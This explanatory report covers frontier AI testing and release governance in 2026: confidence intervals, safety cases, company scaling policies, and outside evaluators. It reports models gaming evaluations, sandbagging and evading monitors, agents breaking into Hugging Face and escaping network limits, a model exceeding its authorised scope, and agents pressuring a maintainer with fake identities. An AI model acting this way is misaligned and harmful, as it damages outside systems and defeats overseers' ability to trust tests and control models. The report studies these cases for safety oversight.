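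The researchers could not exclude the possibility that part of this improvement came from models recognizing the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert behavior. Because the scenarios were designed to tempt the models, neither percentage is an estimate of how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

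When METR (2026), a research nonprofit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reason substantially about its evaluation environment and cheat on tasks. OpenAI also shared incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice something worse too. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide them.

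This argument is reasonable, but it means that good behavior alone can never be enough evidence, and one also needs separate evidence that the monitoring works. METR favors watching how models behave inside the company and not training them on their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks of how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. An outsider with a few weeks' access to a finished model can verify little of this, and METR considers it impossible to do in a traditional evaluation before release.

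### The simulated network and the real one

The Last Ones has no defenders who respond to an attack, and setting off alarms carries no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active defenses.

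Epoch AI, a research organization, reports that skeptics of the alarm over Mythos argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair objection to reading a benchmark score as a prediction of disaster. But the tests could still have measured real capabilities, because safeguards, better defenses or a lack of interested attackers could also explain the absence of a catastrophe.

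Deployment can also reveal problems that no test was designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Employees saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring that covers each task from start to finish. Weidinger and colleagues also recommend using evidence from deployment to correct earlier tests.

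A model may differ from the version tested, even if both have the same name. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. An evaluation report should therefore identify the exact version tested and the tools and safeguards it had.

### What ten attempts can show

Even if all four premises hold, chance strongly affects the result of only ten attempts. Three successes in ten give an estimated success rate of 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. At a true rate of 7 percent, a model would get three or more successes only about one time in 40, and at 65 percent it would get three or fewer about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with AISI's result.

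The newer checkpoint's six successes give an interval of roughly 26 to 88 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. If both checkpoints had a 45 percent chance of finishing, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these two counts are weak evidence that it is.

Claude Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts at the range and never finished. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. This chance is 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So after zero successes in ten attempts, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 26 percent. A tester would need 59 consecutive failures to lower the bound to 5 percent, and 299 to lower it to 1 percent. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts would take about 30 billion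 tokens.

If attempts are independent, a model that breaks into a network 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. Real attackers can try more than ten times. An attacker who used the model once against each of 50 similar networks would have about a 92 percent chance of getting into at least one. A release committee should therefore ask how many attempts users could make, as well as how often one attempt succeeds.

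Counting steps helps, because a model that regularly gets through half of an attack is closer to finishing than one that stops at the second step. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so the fact that it never finished the attack should not have been very reassuring. But more attempts reduce only the error due to luck. Even a thousand runs on a range without defenders would not show how the model performs against defenders.

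### Three scores for one model

METR usually reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. GPT-5.6 Sol made this difficult because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for such attempts. Suppose a company's policy said that it would hold back any model with a time horizon above 48 hours:

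| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Result under the hypothetical 48-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the limit, even at the top of the interval |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above the limit, but the interval includes values below it |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported | Far above the limit |

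The model and its attempts are the same in every row. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring what the model can do within the rules. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this method can underestimate ability, which is the more dangerous error when the limit exists to catch powerful models. Counting cheating as success can overestimate ability. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

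METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Fixing the scoring rule in advance, as drug sponsors do with their endpoints, would stop a company from choosing the most favorable result afterwards. That would not be enough here, because METR already had a standard rule, and a company applying it mechanically would have concluded that the model passed comfortably. The policy would also have to specify what happens when defensible rules lead to opposite conclusions. It would probably be sensible to treat the test as inconclusive, fix the tasks that the model exploited and run the test again.

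### Lack of ability and working safeguards

Heron's maker could defend a release by arguing that Heron can't break into a hospital's network, or that it can but the safeguards prevent customers from using it that way. Goemans and colleagues call the first an inability argument and the second a control argument. (A third kind, trustworthiness, holds that a capable model will consistently choose to behave well, and it depends heavily on the premise that models act the same in tests as in use.)

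The two arguments need different tests. To show inability, testers remove the safeguards and try to get the best performance they can. If the model refuses, the test does not show whether it has the ability. To show that safeguards work, testers leave them on and hire people to get around them. A low success rate may only mean that these people gave up early. Sound evidence of inability also covers more situations, because it still holds after a thief copies the model or the company publishes the weights, when filters on the company's servers would no longer help.

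A safety case can combine an inability claim with a claim about safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for an imaginary AI assistant that could meaningfully help a malicious beginner. The developer first argues that the assistant cannot pose the risk except by helping such beginners, which is the inability claim. It then argues that the safeguards keep the risk from beginners below a stated limit.

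For the second claim, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the assistant to answer them despite its safeguards. The developer records how long each success takes. To calculate how much risk the assistant adds, the developer combines these times with expert estimates of how many people would attempt the harm and how long they would keep trying.

Suppose that 200 amateurs a year try to break into hospital networks and 1 percent succeed, causing two intrusions. With access to Heron without safeguards, 5 percent would succeed, causing ten. The testers find that getting past the safeguards takes so long that most amateurs would give up, which lowers the estimate to three intrusions a year, one more than without Heron. If the company has set its limit at two added intrusions a year, it may release Heron. The testers keep looking for ways around the safeguards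 after release. If they find a quicker one that pushes the estimate of added intrusions toward two, the company has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches the limit.

This argument can fail at many points. The testers may be less skilled than real attackers, or repairs may take longer than the month allowed in the example. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write such objections, which they call defeaters, into the safety case so that a reviewer can see where the argument might fail.

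They are also wary of numerical limits, because they think nobody could yet reliably evaluate a quantitative risk threshold for frontier AI, and tying test scores to one would suggest a rigor that did not exist. Clymer and colleagues' calculation does depend on surveys of expert judgment, and the figure of 200 amateurs could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Changes in the estimate may be more trustworthy than the estimate itself. For example, if the testers needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards in March and 4 hours in May, the company has a problem regardless of how many amateurs there are.

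Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a more basic criticism from the standpoint of safety engineering. Safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace follow a system from early development to retirement. In AI, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they couldn't find a serious problem with it. Aircraft engines, the researchers point out, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests before release are only one part of the argument. An AI safety case would therefore have to cover, for example, how the developer changed the training to limit dangerous abilities. Goemans and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024 that a case covering all risks over a system's whole life did not seem feasible yet, and offered their template as a building block.

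Companies have started to move in this direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

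## Release decisions made inside AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on what the company will do if one of its models turns out to be dangerous. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether to release the model, and can revise the policy.

### Who decides under each policy

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

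At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's safety leaders reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment, running more evaluations or strengthening the protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision under the framework.

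Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. It sets thresholds for four abilities:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- acting with enough access and autonomy inside an important organization that sabotage becomes plausible
- automating or dramatically speeding up the research of large expert teams, especially in AI

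None of Anthropic's thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so a model that OpenAI would rate Critical in cybersecurity might not cross any of them.

Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and the company's plans may go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. The reports aren't timed to model releases, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

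| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group | Subject experts, then colleagues who criticize their draft |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board does | Oversees decisions and can reverse them | Hears of most decisions afterwards, but must approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors |
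| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards before deployment (High) or already during development (Critical) | Planned protections and a published risk analysis, with a promise to delay only in certain situations |

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company prepares a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level," and an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. That version extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind tests its models with both automated evaluations and manual attacks by specialist teams, Kumari reports.

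### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that it needed no further ones. Version 3.0 dropped this unconditional rule in February 2026.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those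 recommendations if other companies don't.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

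Suppose that Heron's maker had adopted this policy, that Heron could replace the company's entire research staff, and that a careless rival was two months behind. Neither promise would apply. If the company justified going ahead mainly by pointing to the rival, it would need the approval of its board and trust, but it wouldn't have to wait. This may well be the usual situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart," as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. (OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.)

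*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. It also admits that it had been easy to read the policy as a binding promise. This account of the old text is fair, but it means the pledge never protected the public as firmly as it seemed to. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, took a mixed view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep in practice, but it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

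Anthropic has also revised its definition of "highly capable." The definition is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The July revision clarified that it isn't enough for progress to be much faster than it would have been without AI tools, since AI might, for instance, only be offsetting a slowdown.

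In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. That sounds very close to the threshold, but if METR was comparing actual progress with progress without AI, its finding doesn't show whether the threshold has been met under the July wording. Anthropic explained the revision publicly, and there is a reasonable argument for it. Still, a fairly technical change in a definition can decide whether the promises to delay apply, and the company makes such changes itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

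### The Hugging Face incident

On July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and the attack lasted until July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them.

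Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the incident involved an unreleased model, so no release committee could have prevented it. The test itself created the danger. Tests of a dangerous ability are most informative with the safeguards off, but such tests are also among the riskiest things a developer does with a model. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack, which means that its own experiments were less well guarded than its customers' use of its models.

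OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that it had focused its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It had not monitored every training run or other activity in which models could use tools.

OpenAI then immediately halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after a separate review. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements.

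Under a new OpenAI rule, if the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the people who want to continue must show that nothing is wrong. OpenAI said that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a considerable amount for a company short of computing power, and a competitor could use less by monitoring less.

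By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its employees, and another before public release. It also favored training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI said the incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

Anthropic warns in its policy that models widely used inside an AI company might be able to manipulate how the company trains their successors, and even the evidence it uses to judge whether those successors are safe. A committee that first examined a model at public release might then be too late, because an earlier model could already have tampered with the evidence. This concern is hypothetical so far, but it is a good reason to require a decision before internal deployment.

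Anthropic's rules for that decision are mostly internal. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments based on the company's risk assessments. Outsiders may learn of these deployments only afterwards, so they can criticize them but usually can't prevent them. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also review how the company decided on such deployments between reports and whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

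### GPT-6 Astra from August to September

OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the incident when another model, Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, did unexpectedly well in cybersecurity evaluations. On the evening of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

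OpenAI acted on the tests even though they were preliminary. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations. It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was the sensible response to an uncertain result about a model that might be dangerous, because waiting to be sure would have left Astra under the old controls for another 25 days.

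On August 18, much of the work on Astra was still on hold while OpenAI moved it to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment research. On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra was indeed Critical, the first model it had rated at that level. Automated tests and expert assessments both supported this conclusion. Astra scored perfectly on one public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so the company built another test from flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test.

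The same announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), also stated that the safeguards were now good enough for release. This was a separate judgment, and the evidence for it is harder to assess. On a set of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also has filters and account checks to catch misuse. It is not clear whether 91.5 percent is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had criticized the framework for leaving it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for safeguards against misuse. It had also described the Critical threshold for cyberattacks as sounding extremely high, but a model reached it within a year and a half.

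Another test imitated the Hugging Face evaluation and gave the models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model might recognize such a test, especially one based on a well-known incident.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and the model's Critical rating affected who could use which functions. A small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work through a program called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users got a version whose safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November,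 OpenAI also gave access in stages to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that selected customers got it first and that all approved members of a program for authorized security work would follow within weeks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), one of the release documents, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI saw this mostly under such instructions, and it stressed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for instance, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

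METR's earlier caution about models that show fewer faults applies to that last result. An independent reviewer might still have approved the release, with its restrictions and extra monitoring. But the public, as usual, got the full system card only at launch. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added to the card an appendix on "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra. The company was thus using the model in a new kind of product within a month of launch.

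### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

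The two decisions concerned different problems. OpenAI considered Astra dangerous if malicious people used it, but thought it could limit what such users could do with it. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior, because it exceeded its instructions. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, since the model may do it for an honest customer too.

The framework's two thresholds cover what a model can do, not whether it stays within its authorized scope. OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior and that its safeguards had to extend beyond the existing framework. That seems to be the standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or what result would let OpenAI release it.

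OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run had got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the controls OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident had not ended the need for emergency stops. OpenAI later said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

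### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Anthropic announced its own delays on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to develop it safely. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and he recommended that Congress require 60 to 90 days.

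A 14-day wait might catch a problem like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its own agents nine days after it started. But it would have ended well before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion about Astra, which took 25 days from the first warning. Unlike an approval step, a fixed wait can also end without anyone having decided that the model is safe to use.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Some newspapers, including The National, described the postponement as a delay to the model's release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models. It had pushed back the full internal deployment of one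 model as well. Pretraining is the earliest of the three stages affected, before there is a new model to test.

Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay to pretraining. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company plans to assign more than 100 additional engineers to safety. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. It will judge that progress itself, and Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

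### The objection to self-approval

A company that approves its own model has a conflict of interest. If it withholds approval, it loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while much of the harm from a wrong approval would fall on other people. When the evidence is ambiguous, as with Astra's 91.5 percent, people who want to launch will tend to find it good enough, even if they are acting in good faith. The pressure on Anthropic may also have grown in November, when it sold shares to the public for the first time. In September, Amodei had conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

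Anthropic's policy has some protections against this. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate against them. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. An outside review of a report's substance is mandatory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI concluded that the Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which could let them check more.

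The companies reply that they have repeatedly given up time and money for safety. Amodei also argues that a responsible company can start a "race to the top." He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate." He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

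Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, responded to Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI now also favor binding rules. Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on the same day that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, partly so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially.

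The best evidence for the companies is OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The August 7 decision also shows how fast a company can act on its own results. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day, while the FDA has 30 days to object to a human trial. The best evidence for the critics is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI misjudged which of its activities were risky and learned of the attack after the victim had made it public. Anthropic's February revision also supports the critics, since it removed an unconditional promise before it had become hard to keep.

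It is impossible to tell from these cases how often self-approval goes wrong. Companies tend to announce the launches they delay, but outsiders can't easily identify the launches they approved that a neutral body would have stopped. Measuring this would require an independent reviewer to examine a sample of approvals with the same evidence the company had. Most of the known delays have also lasted weeks. It is much less certain that a company would hold back a model for a year while a competitor overtook it, and Anthropic no longer promises in its policy that it would.

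## Outside evaluators and auditors

A company that approves its own models can bring in independent evaluators to check its work. Suppose Heron's maker invites three before launch. The first gives Heron another hundred attempts at the mock network. The second reads the transcripts of the company's own twenty attempts and notices that the network had crashed during four of the thirteen failures, so the score should have been seven out of sixteen. The third reads the release committee's minutes instead of testing Heron, and finds that the committee approved the launch two days before the repeat test that the company's policy required.

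None of these visitors would have found what the others did, because they had different jobs.

| Job | Access needed | Time needed | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The model, preferably with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | Days to weeks before release | Often a summary in the developer's system card, sometimes a report of its own |
| Checking the developer's tests | Transcripts, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Usually months | Its own report, subject to the developer's requests for redactions |
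| Auditing compliance with the policy | Unredacted policies, records of decisions and staff | A review of the past year, repeated annually | A finding on compliance, plus a redacted report if the law requires one |

Outside testers often get very little time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and fast access to its written reasoning for only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41 percent of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting and 51 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, after such a short test, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

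A longer test of the finished model would still miss a lot, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. It would come too late to address the risks of internal deployment, and it would show little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work inside AI companies, but the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal evaluation, supports it.

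### Four questions about independence

One can judge an evaluator's independence by asking who chooses it, who pays it, who controls what it publishes, and whether anyone must act on an adverse finding. The same evaluator can be much more independent in some of these respects than in others.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was coming. METR wrote the public report, but it first gave each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. This protects trade secrets, but it also allows a company to withhold its most embarrassing facts. The companies did not have to change anything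 in response to the assessment.

AISI is the most financially independent of the outside evaluators because it is part of a UK government department and doesn't rely on developers for income. It publishes reports under its own name. However, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. AISI can test open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without permission, but only after release, when anyone can download the weights.

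AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as evaluating what frontier models can do and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public," which amounts to a right to test and advise. AISI also does some of the second job in the table, such as stress-testing the monitors that companies use internally.

Outside evaluators can cause accidents too. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. During a routine test in late July, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. They also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI itself disclosed the incident, and in October described changes to the security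 of its tests.

Voluntary testing probably works best when the developer wants to know the results. In 2025, the US center CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to want such flaws fixed, and it could fix them without giving up a product. A developer has much less reason to welcome a finding that it should delay a launch by three months.

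### Embedded evaluators since September

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

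Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is questionable whether Accenture meets this standard. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The fee may be small for a firm of Accenture's size, but the joint business gives it another reason to please Anthropic. A group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic was also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. That would remove the fee, but Anthropic would still choose the evaluator.

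The METR team has six people. *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, while large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners are also backed by a supervisor that can give the bank orders.

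OpenAI took longer. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of assessments, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run.
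- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

OpenAI gives its assessors the internal resources that each evaluation needs, such as training data, source code and conversations with staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The assessors' access is certainly narrower than an employee's. An assessor with access to one training run can't easily discover that the real problem is in another, and before July OpenAI itself had misjudged where the risk was.

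Apollo's terms on publication are fairly good. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for information from conversations with employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

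Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, the fear could reduce what evaluators learn.

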